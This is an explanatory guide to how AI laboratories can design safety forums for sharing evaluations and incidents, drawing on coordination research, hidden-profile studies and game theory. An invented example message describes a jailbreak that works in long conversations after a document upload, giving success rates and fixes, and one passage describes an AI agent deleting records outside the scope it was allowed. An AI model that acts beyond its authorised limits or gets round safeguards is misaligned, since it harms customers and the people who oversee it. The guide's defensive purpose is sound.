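# How AI laboratories can run evaluation and incident-sharing forums that produce usable information

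## What these forums are and what counts as usable information

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI laboratories, compete with one another but face many of the same safety problems. Some exchange safety information through a forum, which is a standing arrangement for several organisations to share what they know in meetings, over a shared channel, or both. Government institutes that test AI models also take part. The body that runs a forum, called its convener, sets the agenda, holds the records and follows up.

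In these forums, organisations compare evaluations and share information about incidents and near misses. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In a joint evaluation, two or more organisations test the same models, or each other's models, and compare the results. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

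Suppose six laboratories each send two people to a one-hour safety call every month. Each laboratory reports that nothing urgent has happened, and nobody changes a model, a test or anything else. Over a year the calls take 144 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. Those hours are part of the coordination cost, which is the time, money and delay involved in making the work of separate organisations fit together. The calls can fail to change anything even if every report is honest. One laboratory may have noticed that a filter had begun to miss a certain kind of request, but not mentioned it because the problem seemed minor and the question was about urgent events.

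### Sharing, reporting and response

People who set up these arrangements often use one phrase for three activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by the Frontier Model Forum, separates them. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

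Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among peers. A laboratory's red team (the staff who attack its own models to find weaknesses) might discover a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The laboratory tells the other five laboratories before any outsider has used the jailbreak, and a month later one of them shares a discovery of its own. Sharing can start before anything goes wrong. Information moves in every direction, and the purpose is to learn and to prevent harm.

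Incident reporting begins with an event, such as an AI agent deleting records in one folder when a customer had only allowed it to tidy another. If the event meets criteria set by law, the laboratory must notify a designated authority within a fixed period. The notice is for oversight and goes only from the laboratory to the authority, so other laboratories may never hear of the event.

The purpose of incident response is to contain and repair the damage. On the night of the deletion, the laboratory's engineers revoke the agent's access, restrict what other copies of it can do and perhaps go back to an earlier version of the model. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants or a government agency may help, so which way information flows depends on the case.

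Combining voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting can harm the voluntary channel. If telling peers about a near miss might oblige a company to notify a regulator, the company will tell its peers less. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises keeping the two separate. It places near misses and other early signals on the voluntary side, because many of them would fall below any sensible legal threshold. It also cautions that a duty to report does not create an ability to respond, since an authority may receive every notice and still have nobody who can act on one. The Frontier Model Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but the argument about near misses does not depend on that interest. Two days after the brief came out, the Frontier Model Forum stated in slides of the same title, for a workshop at the US National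 Institute of Standards and Technology, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### A test for usable output

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can fail in two ways. Participants may share too much, so recipients have to dig through noise, which the brief describes as information "without context, prioritization, or clear relevance to the recipient's decision-making". Participants may also share too little with the people who most need it, because nobody is assigned to receive a given kind of information or act on it. The monthly call of six laboratories fails in both ways, because "nothing urgent" is noise and the engineer who maintains the failing filter is not on the call. The Frontier Model Forum offers no measurements of either failure and bases its warning on reasoning and on its understanding of other industries' experience.

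The remedy is a standard for what a forum should produce. Usable output is information that lets a named recipient change a model, a test, a safeguard or a decision. Two invented messages about the same jailbreak show how the standard works. Here is one that fails it:

> We are seeing more jailbreak activity in long conversations and regard it as a serious concern. Members should review their safeguards. We will share more when we can.

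And here is one that passes:

> To the safeguards leads at all six laboratories: A jailbreak gets the version of our model released on 2 March to answer questions it should refuse. It also works on one openly downloadable model we tried. It works only after about 40 exchanges, and only if the user has uploaded a document. Under those conditions, 31 of 50 attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 50 in short conversations. The attached script repeats the test in 20 minutes, using harmless stand-in questions. Retraining our input filter reduced successes to 19 of 50. Making the output filter read the whole conversation instead of only the latest reply reduced them to 2 of 50. Please call me on the number below before Friday.

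The detailed message contains:

- the affected systems, so that a laboratory whose product uses the downloadable model knows at once that it has a problem;
- the conditions, which let a laboratory that does not accept uploaded documents give the matter a lower priority;
- a way to reproduce the test, without which every recipient would have to design one;
- the fix tried, including the attempt that mostly failed, which may save somebody else a week;
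- a contact who can answer questions while the work is going on.

The safeguards lead at another laboratory can run the script in a morning. If 28 of 50 attempts succeed, she has reason to change her own output filter and a good idea of how to do it. If none succeeds, she can record the result and return to other work. Either result helps her decide what to do. From the vague message, she learns only that she should review her safeguards, which she presumably does already.

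The word "named" matters in the definition because the detailed message would be nearly useless to a policy officer who cannot run a test and does not know which colleague can. A convener therefore has to know who at each laboratory should get each kind of information. Sending information to a wide mailing list can also be hazardous, because a script that reproduces a jailbreak is nearly a jailbreak itself.

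The same standard applies to evaluations. Suppose one laboratory reports that its model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests and another reports 88 per cent. Nobody can act on the difference, because it may come from the models or from the tests. If the laboratories also report that the first counted partial answers as refusals and the second did not, the first can rescore its results and both can see whether any difference remains.

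### Where the idea came from

Proposals for such forums predate the chatbots that made the laboratories famous. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI developers could borrow from the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. They were concerned more with dangerous capabilities than with accidents. For example, a system that could be used for automated hacking might be shared only with organisations that had established security routines or agreed to random inspection. They also asked whether researchers who find a flaw in an AI system should tell the affected parties privately before publishing, as is common with software. The report left these questions, and the design of any such body, to further research.

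Two years later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system "that causes or could cause harm", which includes near misses. They recommended that developers share more about incidents, including through collaborative channels. They said this would need a trusted neutral party to collect private reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names, a secure database, and researchers assigned to look for patterns in it. They included the neutral party because a company that shares an incident risks its reputation, while everyone else benefits from the lesson.

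By 2023 the laboratories themselves were discussing the idea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised on reducing the danger that AI poses to international security. The participants' list of measures included both incident sharing and the sharing of datasets and evaluations, which are the two functions of a forum. They thought some incident sharing might need only an informal meeting between laboratories that already knew each other, while sharing among many parties might need a coordinating body like the computer emergency response teams in cybersecurity. They could not settle which behaviours count as an incident, why a company would take part, or how to ensure that reports were accurate while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

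The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build sharing channels. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

### How experts ranked incident sharing in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues), published in July 2026, is an agenda for the field of AI security. It was written largely by people from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and RAND, an American research institute. It ranks "information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

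The group started with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas of their own and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for work already under way. The group converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale, on which 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and took averages. It then calculated:

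cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which the formula assumes will contribute an equal share alongside the efforts that already exist.

The two headline ranks do not belong to the same project. The experts had scored three separate projects, and the group merged them afterwards.

| Project as the experts scored it | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
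|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence about threats with the laboratories | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Recommending protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (7th) |
| Building an organisation for sharing, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 |

Threat intelligence, which the group filed under government support for the laboratories, ranked second in importance. The protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, up from seventh after the group left another project out of the published list. The ISAC for AI, the project most like a standing forum, ranked seventh in importance and was about one-seventh as cost-effective as the protocols. Its importance score was a little higher than theirs, so the gap comes from the formula's denominator, because either the experts expected it to take more effort, the researchers found more existing efforts, or both.

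Small changes in opinion would also rearrange the list. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points to that expert's converted score. If all fourteen experts rated the ISAC project, two such changes would raise its average by about 13 points and move it from seventh place to first. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the steep scale may amplify extreme ratings and that recruiting through professional networks may have skewed the panel. They also disclose that Irregular could gain business from several of the recommendations, and name those on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private investment. The conflict of interest therefore seems to affect incident sharing less than many of the other recommendations.

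The ranking is decent evidence that a small panel of security specialists wants this exchange, and weaker evidence that a new organisation is the best way to get it. Based on these scores, agreeing on how to describe an incident and pass it on is the low-effort way to start. The experts' scores for these three projects don't apply to the forum's other job, comparing evaluations.

Gekker and colleagues say successful sharing requires early warnings, practical indicators and mitigation advice that participants can act on while a threat is still active. They put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, partly because a vulnerability in a frontier model may stop mattering within months. The laboratory with the jailbreak therefore need not wait for the fix before sending the detailed message. It could send the affected version, the conditions and a telephone number on the first day, and the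 script and the filter results when it has them.

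## What recurring meetings between organisations cost, and what makes meetings useful

The six laboratories on the monthly safety call spend 144 hours a year on the call itself, and more than that preparing for it and following up. Before each call, somebody at every laboratory has to find out what the red team and the safeguards team have seen, and a lawyer has to decide how much of it the company may tell its competitors. Afterwards, somebody has to write a note for colleagues and make sure the company does what it promised.

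### The price of a monthly meeting

A fuller estimate multiplies four numbers:

yearly person-hours = organisations × attendees from each × meetings a year × hours per attendee per meeting

The last number covers preparation, clearance by lawyers and follow-up as well as the meeting itself. Suppose each laboratory sends a safeguards lead, an evaluation lead, a policy officer and a lawyer. Each of them spends four hours per meeting: an hour and a half preparing, half an hour on clearance, an hour in the meeting and an hour on follow-up. With six laboratories and twelve meetings a year, the total is 6 × 4 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 hours. That is eight times the hours on the original call, and about two-thirds of one person's working year.

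At an assumed $200 an hour, the six laboratories together pay about $230,000, which they can easily afford. Their safeguards leads' time is harder to spare, and each attendee gives up 48 hours, more than a working week that could have gone to repairing filters. All these inputs are guesses, which a convener can replace by asking attendees to log their time for two months.

If a message like the detailed jailbreak one saves each of five recipients a 40-hour week, it saves 200 hours in total, and the forum needs about six such messages a year to save as much time as it takes up. This calculation may underestimate the value of meetings, because a single warning that prevents a serious accident could justify many years of them. It may also overestimate their value, because it should count only information that would not have been shared otherwise, and a laboratory with a list of telephone numbers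 could have sent the message without a meeting.

Person-hours measure the time spent in meetings. The number of pairs of members gives a rough idea of how much the members have to agree on, since any two organisations may differ over what counts as an incident, how to score a partial answer, or whether a contractor may see a script that reproduces a jailbreak. A forum of n organisations has n(n−1)/2 pairs. If it grows from six members to ten, its yearly person-hours rise by two-thirds, to 1,920, while the number of pairs triples, from 15 to 45.

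If the convener writes one template and one set of confidentiality terms, six laboratories need only six links, one from each laboratory to the shared standard, instead of fifteen agreements between pairs. Laboratories will still differ in how they work, so two evaluation leads whose refusal rates disagree still have to compare their scoring rules. Fifteen is therefore the maximum number of separate negotiations, and a good convener keeps the actual number well below it.

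Adding laboratories also leaves each one less time to speak. In a one-hour meeting, each laboratory gets ten minutes if six attend and six minutes if ten attend. If six laboratories send 24 people in total and everyone speaks, each person gets two and a half minutes, which is only enough for a brief status update.

### Why people underestimate the work

Malone and Crowston (1993), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, drew together ideas from computer science, economics, psychology and several other fields. They treated coordination as the management of dependencies among activities. On that view, two laboratories whose work does not depend on each other have nothing to coordinate, however often they meet. Malone and Crowston analysed several kinds of dependency, and four of them turn up in a safety forum:

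- Shared resources. Six red teams may all want the same fortnight with the testing staff of a government institute.
- Producer and consumer. One laboratory writes a test script and another has to run it, so the script must work on the second laboratory's systems and arrive while the jailbreak still matters.
- Simultaneity. If one laboratory publishes a jailbreak on Monday and the others repair their filters on Thursday, attackers have three days.
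- Task and subtask. Six laboratories may each take a sixth of a long list of attacks, and somebody has to be able to add the results together at the end.

Few of these cases need a standing meeting. A booking calendar can handle the demands on the institute's staff, a template can take care of the script, and an agreed publication date can address the race to repair filters. Conversation is useful mainly in the last case, when people have to decide how to split a job or work out why two sets of results disagree.

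Plans for joint work often leave such arrangements out. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, attributed this to lay theories of organising, the everyday assumptions people bring to working together. The laboratories with the long list of attacks could make the same mistake. Once each has taken a sixth of the list, the plan looks finished, even though nobody has agreed to reconcile their six ways of scoring. They discover the omission only when the results come in.

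Chris Huxham and Siv Vangen, two British management researchers, observed many kinds of partnerships between organisations for 15 years while working for them as facilitators, consultants and trainers. They recorded in detail the difficulties managers met and what the managers said. *Doing Things Collaboratively*, which they published in 2004, contrasts collaborative advantage with collaborative inertia. Collaborative advantage means achieving something that none of the organisations could have achieved alone. Collaborative inertia, which they saw very frequently in practice, means negligible output, extremely slow output, or success that came only with a good deal of pain.

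Some of the problems Huxham and Vangen described arise because organisations join a collaboration for different reasons, some of them hidden. One manager told them that his company cared little about an alliance's declared purpose and mostly wanted experience of doing business in China. A laboratory might likewise join a safety forum to be seen there, or to hear what its rivals are working on. Individuals also have their own aims. Discussing all these aims openly can reveal differences that nobody can reconcile, so Huxham and Vangen concluded that partners often do better to start on a small, concrete action before they fully agree on the collaboration's purpose. Success then builds enough trust for a larger action.

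That trust is fragile because it rests on particular people, and a reorganisation or a job change can end it suddenly. One group that Huxham and Vangen followed took three forms in three years and ended as a partnership between two organisations, with a related but different purpose. AI safety staff change jobs too, so a forum that depends on two safeguards leads who get on well needs a way to introduce their successors.

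Huxham and Vangen also often heard about "partnership fatigue". People in public services regularly attended meetings of five or six collaborative schemes, and one manager said that her organisation belonged to 56. Even staff at the centre of a collaboration often could not name its members without looking them up. A new forum for AI laboratories therefore needs the same few people that other working groups have asked for, and its 1,152 hours come on top of the time they have already promised elsewhere.

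The convener's position is stronger than it looks, because the manager of a network is often the only person whose main job is the network between meetings. Huxham and Vangen found that the more successful leaders combined support for members with some manipulation and pressure, though they admitted that they had no hard evidence for this. A member of one city partnership said it succeeded because its convener was "a thug" who pushed out people who did not do their share of the work. A convener whose members can leave at any time must use such methods sparingly, but someone still has to chase laboratories that have not sent the results they promised.

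Their strongest advice was "don't do it unless you have to", though they added that the benefit may lie in the relationship rather than the output. This matters for a safety forum, because an engineer who has met her counterpart may be quicker to phone at two in the morning. But it is also an easy excuse for a forum that produces nothing. Their evidence shows how collaborations get stuck but not how often they fail, and organisations that call in facilitators may have more trouble than most.

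### Evidence from university projects

*Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from the American research centre NESCent, includes abstracts of three studies of scientific collaboration by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler. The first, from 2005, covered 62 research collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those that spanned fewer, but projects that spanned more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person slightly reduced this disadvantage.

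Differences between employers therefore caused more trouble than differences between disciplines. Safety staff at AI laboratories share much of a discipline and often read the same papers, but this common training will not by itself overcome separate computer systems, legal departments and reporting lines.

A later, larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), examined coordination activities in 491 collaborations, along with outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators predicted outcomes particularly well. Projects with more universities did less coordination and had fewer outcomes.

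The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one thing is linked to another through a third. They tested whether the number of universities in a project was linked to its outcomes through the amount of coordination. Projects with more universities coordinated less, and this insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship between working across universities and getting results.

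This is a stronger argument for particular kinds of work than for more meetings, because a project can meet every month without ever deciding who will do what. In the jailbreak example, the useful steps would be to name the person at each laboratory who will run the script and to set the day they will report back. Those two decisions take five minutes if the convener has prepared them.

The third study, from 2008, looked at 3,911 pairs of collaborators from the most recent of these projects. People who had worked together on an earlier project had stronger working ties in the current one and were hindered less by distance and differences in discipline. This agrees with Huxham and Vangen's advice to start small. Two laboratories that have already compared one modest test should find the next comparison easier, at least while the same people remain in their jobs.

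None of these studies randomly assigned projects to have more or fewer partners. Ambitious projects may attract more universities and also fail more often for unrelated reasons, and members of a project that is going well may find it easier to keep talking. The 2007 result is still the best measurement here of how organisational boundaries affect joint work, and its main finding is plausible enough to act on. Dividing up responsibility takes little effort, and a convener can try it at the next meeting.

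### Whether a meeting felt useful

Attendees' views on whether a forum is working are worth having, but people are poor judges of how well their own group has reasoned. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a 1989 experiment by Sniezek and Henry in which 98 per cent of participants believed that their group's judgements ranked in the top half for accuracy.

Members' satisfaction with a forum is some evidence of whether it is useful. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and 17,279 people. Teams that shared more information performed better, were more cohesive and were more satisfied with their decisions. A forum whose members think it a waste of time is therefore probably not exchanging much. Satisfaction is weaker evidence that a forum is exchanging information, because members may enjoy a meeting for the company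 or for the reassurance of hearing that others have the same problems.

Researchers can record what people do in a meeting instead of relying on opinion. In *Story-Telling, Well-Organized, or Solution-Focused Meeting?*, Allen and Lehmann-Willenbrock ran 101 problem-solving meetings in a laboratory and coded the participants' behaviour to see how it related to performance. They found four types of meeting: story-telling, well-organised networking, solution-focused and problem-focused. A monthly call on which each laboratory recounts its month sounds like the story-telling type. Full coding would be far too much work for a small forum, and competitors are unlikely to agree to the recordings, but the convener can ask recipients a few weeks later whether they ran the test and whether they changed anything as a result. Those answers are about results, so it makes sense to keep them separate from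 the satisfaction scores.

### Why groups discuss what everybody knows

A group of honest, friendly people can still fail to combine what its members know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, group tasks in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a small example about two job candidates, and the same numbers can describe three laboratories that must recommend one of two filters.

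Filter A has six merits and three faults, while filter B has three merits and six faults, so A is clearly better. All three laboratories know A's three faults and B's three merits. Each laboratory also knows two of A's merits and two of B's faults that neither of the others knows.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| What each laboratory knows | 2 for, 3 against | 3 for, 2 against |
| What the three know together | 6 for, 3 against | 3 for, 6 against |

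Each laboratory arrives at the meeting preferring filter B. They take their agreement as confirmation and recommend the worse filter after ten minutes, even though everyone told the truth.

The experiment that made the problem famous had the same structure on a larger scale. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students at Miami University in Ohio to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. They first had other students rate a range of personal details and policy positions, to learn which facts people would count as good, bad or neutral. They then wrote a profile of 16 facts for each candidate and made candidate A the best of the three.

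Students read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four to choose one. In some groups every member read the full profiles. In others each member read only part of them, although the four members together still had everything. For 84 students, who formed 21 groups, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member would arrive preferring B:

| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
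|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

The researchers hid A's merits by giving each of the four members a different two of A's eight good points but all of A's bad points. Each member also received a different one of B's four bad points. In further groups, the researchers again hid A's merits but gave two members a sheet that favoured B and two a sheet that favoured C. They expected members who disagreed at the start to search their information more thoroughly.

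According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 83 per cent of groups chose candidate A when every member had read all the facts. Collins notes that groups rarely chose A when the facts were divided among members. They generally chose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Stasser and Titus also tested what members remembered about the candidates before and after they talked, and found that discussion tended to preserve members' distorted views of the candidates instead of correcting them.

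Stasser and Titus explained the result with a biased sampling model. People in a discussion mention only a sample of what they know, and two things bias that sample. A fact that many members know has more chances to come up, and members tend to recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer.

The more people know a fact, the more likely it is to come up in a meeting. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, independently of the others. If k people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.3, a fact that only one laboratory knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact that all six laboratories know comes up 88 per cent of the time. In a forum of ten, the figure for the fact everyone knows rises to 97 per cent, while the figure for the fact known to one laboratory stays at 30. Adding members does bring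 in more unique facts, but the time for discussing them has to be shared with common knowledge that is now almost certain to come up.

There may also be a social reason. People seem to rate one another as more capable when they exchange facts the listener already knows, so a junior member can win approval by repeating common knowledge and takes a small risk by saying something new. Members the group already regards as experts or leaders more readily bring up facts the others don't know, presumably because they have less to prove.

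### How robust the finding is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment on group decisions, reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option in a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which used the method with company board members instead of students, concludes from the same meta-analysis that groups tend to stay with the option most members preferred beforehand.

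Larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend a greater share of the time on shared facts, without necessarily mentioning more of the unique ones. But the evidence on size is limited because most experiments used groups of three or four. In the heart-rate experiment, which had groups of three to six, size did not significantly affect the results.

In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether the students had disagreed about what makes a good president or had not cared enough to think hard. They attached a rating to every characteristic, so that nobody could dispute its value, and paid participants for choosing the best candidate. The participants' preferences became much more alike, but the groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. This suggests that good incentives are not enough, even when a group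 agrees on what makes an answer right and has all the facts among its members.

Even a full exchange of information may not solve the problem. In one of the two experiments in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants first received partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though no group was present to press them into agreement. As the paper's title suggests, people judge a new fact in light of the preference they already have.

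A forum therefore has two separate problems to solve, because participants never mention some facts and mention others only after the listeners have made up their minds.

### What helps

*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) suggests that a convener should aim to get members to discuss information the others don't have. In the study, groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All members received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the rest evenly among them. As usual, the groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

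This suggests opening the monthly call with "What have you seen this month that the other five have probably not seen?" instead of "Has anything urgent happened?", to which laboratories tend to give the same answer as each other. The new question would have given the laboratory with the failing filter a reason to mention it. Better still, each laboratory can send its answer to the convener in writing two days beforehand. The convener removes whatever all six have reported, which nobody needs to discuss, and builds the agenda from the rest.

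Written contributions also help with the second leak if they arrive early enough. If the safeguards leads read all six sets of facts before anyone proposes a fix, fewer of them will have a favourite fix to defend. This is an inference from Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's result, which they did not test on forums. Reading the facts first would take no extra time, since each attendee already spends an hour and a half preparing.

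Naming who holds which expertise should also help, because recognised experts tend to raise facts that others don't have. If the convener opens by saying that one laboratory has tested long conversations, another has tested uploaded documents and a third runs the openly downloadable model, everyone knows whom to ask, and each speaker has the standing to say something unfamiliar. This also helps identify people who may not need to attend because they have no area to speak for.

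Groups may also do better when they believe the question has a demonstrably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea with students who discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they could only make a judgement. A forum can often choose which kind of question it asks. Each laboratory can find the answer to "Does the script succeed on your current model, and how often out of 50?", whereas "How worried should we be about long conversations?" calls for opinions.

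Another option is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group seems to prefer. In experiments this has produced better decisions than free discussion, but also more personal friction, and the gain may shrink when the hidden profile is strong. Rivals who have only recently agreed to talk have little goodwill to lose, so most forums should try written contributions first.

Debriefs, in which participants in the same event review it together, seem well suited to a forum for similar reasons. After a joint evaluation or an incident that affected several laboratories, each participant has seen something the others missed, and they are all trying to explain a real event. Unlike a general discussion of "the threat landscape", a debrief also has a sequence of events to follow. The convener can take these in order, asking each laboratory what it saw, what it expected to see and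 what it did next, and leave proposals for a fix until everybody has answered.

### From student groups to rival laboratories

Most of this research involves students who met once, or people who had at least agreed to work on the same project. Forum members compete with one another and bring lawyers. Some differences between these groups and a forum make the research understate what a forum can do, and others make it overstate it.

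The size of the eightfold gap between hidden profiles and fully shared information does not apply to real forums, because researchers deliberately arranged the facts in these experiments so that every member's share would mislead. Stasser and Titus also described milder cases. If seven points favour option A and four favour option B, and each of three members knows three points for A and two for B, then every member already prefers A and the group will choose correctly even if it pools nothing. A meeting on such a question is harmless but unnecessary. A meeting could change the decision when there is a hidden profile, but an ordinary meeting is likely to fail in that case.

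Members of a forum also do not usually have to agree on one choice. Stasser and Titus built their model for unstructured, face-to-face discussions that must end in consensus. When six laboratories hear about a jailbreak, each decides what to do about its own filters, and one can act on a fact that the other five ignore. The pull towards an early majority should therefore be weaker in a forum than in the experiments, except when members write a joint statement or adopt a common test.

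Legal clearance makes the problem worse, and the experiments do not include it. Facts that are already public, which everyone knows, need little clearance, while a fact that only one laboratory holds is the most likely to be held up by its legal department. If clearance lets through one unique fact in three, the chance that such a fact comes up in the earlier calculation falls from 30 per cent to 10, while the chance for a fact that all six laboratories know stays at 88. Careful lawyers can cause this loss without any bad faith, and deliberate withholding by rivals adds to it.

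The projects Cummings and Kiesler studied are closer to a forum because they crossed organisational boundaries and lasted long enough to produce something. But universities gain prestige by publishing their findings, while a company may gain more by withholding them. Pairs of researchers worked better together because of their experience on shared projects, so it would be optimistic to expect the same benefit from years of attending the same calls.

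A convener can find out with fairly little effort how far the problem affects a particular forum. She lists each fact that comes up over three meetings, then asks every laboratory which facts it already knew. If 40 facts came up and all six laboratories already knew 35 of them, the members spent most of their time repeating what everyone knew. She can then put the other five facts in a written note and ask the members whether they would still want the call.

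## Why competing laboratories hold information back

Laboratories also withhold information on purpose. The laboratory in the earlier example would need staff time to write a warning about its failing filter for the other five, and the warning might reach a journalist or a court. The other five would get most of the benefit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can help work out when the laboratory would send the warning anyway.

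### The sharing game

Imagine two laboratories that each learn of one incident in every round, say every month. Each decides whether to share it without knowing what the other will do. Sharing costs the sharer c, which covers staff time, legal risk and any advantage the rival gains. It gives the other laboratory b, which is larger than c. With b = 5 and c = 2, in arbitrary units, one laboratory's payoffs are:

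| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory shares | b − c = 3 | −c = −2 |
| This laboratory withholds | b = 5 | 0 |

Two laboratories that decide only once whether to share information face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off by c if it withholds than if it shares, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 3 if both had shared.

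Meeting again can change the answer. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a laboratory puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next month counts as 9 today. A laboratory that expects the forum to close soon has a low δ. Suppose both laboratories share until one catches the other withholding, after which neither ever shares again. If withholding always comes to light, the calculation takes four steps:

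1. A laboratory that always shares gets b − c in every round. The total is (b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (b − c)/(1 − δ).
2. A laboratory that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards.
3. Sharing is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, so the condition is δ ≥ c/b.

In the example c/b is 0.4, and a laboratory with δ = 0.9 shares comfortably.

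But withholding rarely comes to light so reliably. Suppose the other laboratory notices a withheld incident only with probability p in each round. Call the value of withholding until caught W. The laboratory gets b now, and with probability 1 − p it escapes notice and starts the next round in the same position:

1. W = b + δ(1 − p)W, so W = b/(1 − δ + δp).
2. Sharing is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b/(1 − δ + δp).
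3. Cross-multiplying and cancelling b(1 − δ) from both sides leaves δpb ≥ c(1 − δ + δp).
4. Dividing by b and by the bracket gives δp/(1 − δ + δp) ≥ c/b.

When p is 1, this reduces to the earlier condition. With b = 5, c = 2 and δ = 0.9, it becomes 0.9p ≥ 0.4(0.1 + 0.9p), so p must be at least 0.04/0.54, or about 0.074. The laboratories have to notice about one withheld incident in thirteen. If they notice only one in twenty, withholding is worth 34.5 units, compared with 30 for always sharing.

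The condition rearranges to p ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)), which makes it easy to try other numbers:

| Case | Share of withheld incidents the others must notice |
|---|---|
| b = 5, c = 2, δ = 0.9 | 7% |
| Cost of sharing doubles (c = 4) | 44% |
| Value to the recipient halves (b = 2.5) | 44% |
| Forum looks less likely to last (δ = 0.7) | 29% |

Once the cost of sending a message, c, exceeds 4.5, sharing collapses even if everyone notices everything. The cost and value rows match because only the ratio of c to the message's value to its recipients, b, matters. A convener who doubles the value of messages to their recipients therefore promotes honesty as much as a lawyer who halves the risk of sending them.

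These results depend on strong assumptions: the two laboratories are alike, b and c never change, an incident turns up every round, and nobody makes a false accusation. In practice, a laboratory that had no incidents in a month looks just like one that is hiding them, and a permanent penalty would let a single mistake end the forum. Suspending the suspected laboratory for a few months does less damage when the suspicion is wrong, but it also deters less, so p has to be higher. Even when the conditions hold, they only make lasting sharing possible, because two laboratories that expect each other to stay silent still have no reason to share first.

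### Free-riding, customers and repeated play

Economists studied this problem in cybersecurity well before AI laboratories faced it. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) concentrated on free-riding. If a company can use its partner's security information in place of its own spending, it spends less. Requiring companies to share may still leave society better off, because each gets more protection for its money. But companies will not keep to a sharing agreement without a further incentive, such as a charge on one member for another's losses.

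Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by considering how customers respond. In their model, two competing companies choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Shared information can leak and damage the company that provided it, but sharing can also raise customers' confidence and demand for both companies' products. It also softens price competition. When one company shares or invests more, the other does the same. Close rivals, whose customers can easily switch between their products, gain more from sharing than distant ones.

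Shared security information has leaked before. Gal-Or and Ghose report that NGSS, a security company, broke with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, in January 2003. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed NGSS's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. A forum that holds working jailbreaks would be a similarly attractive target for hackers.

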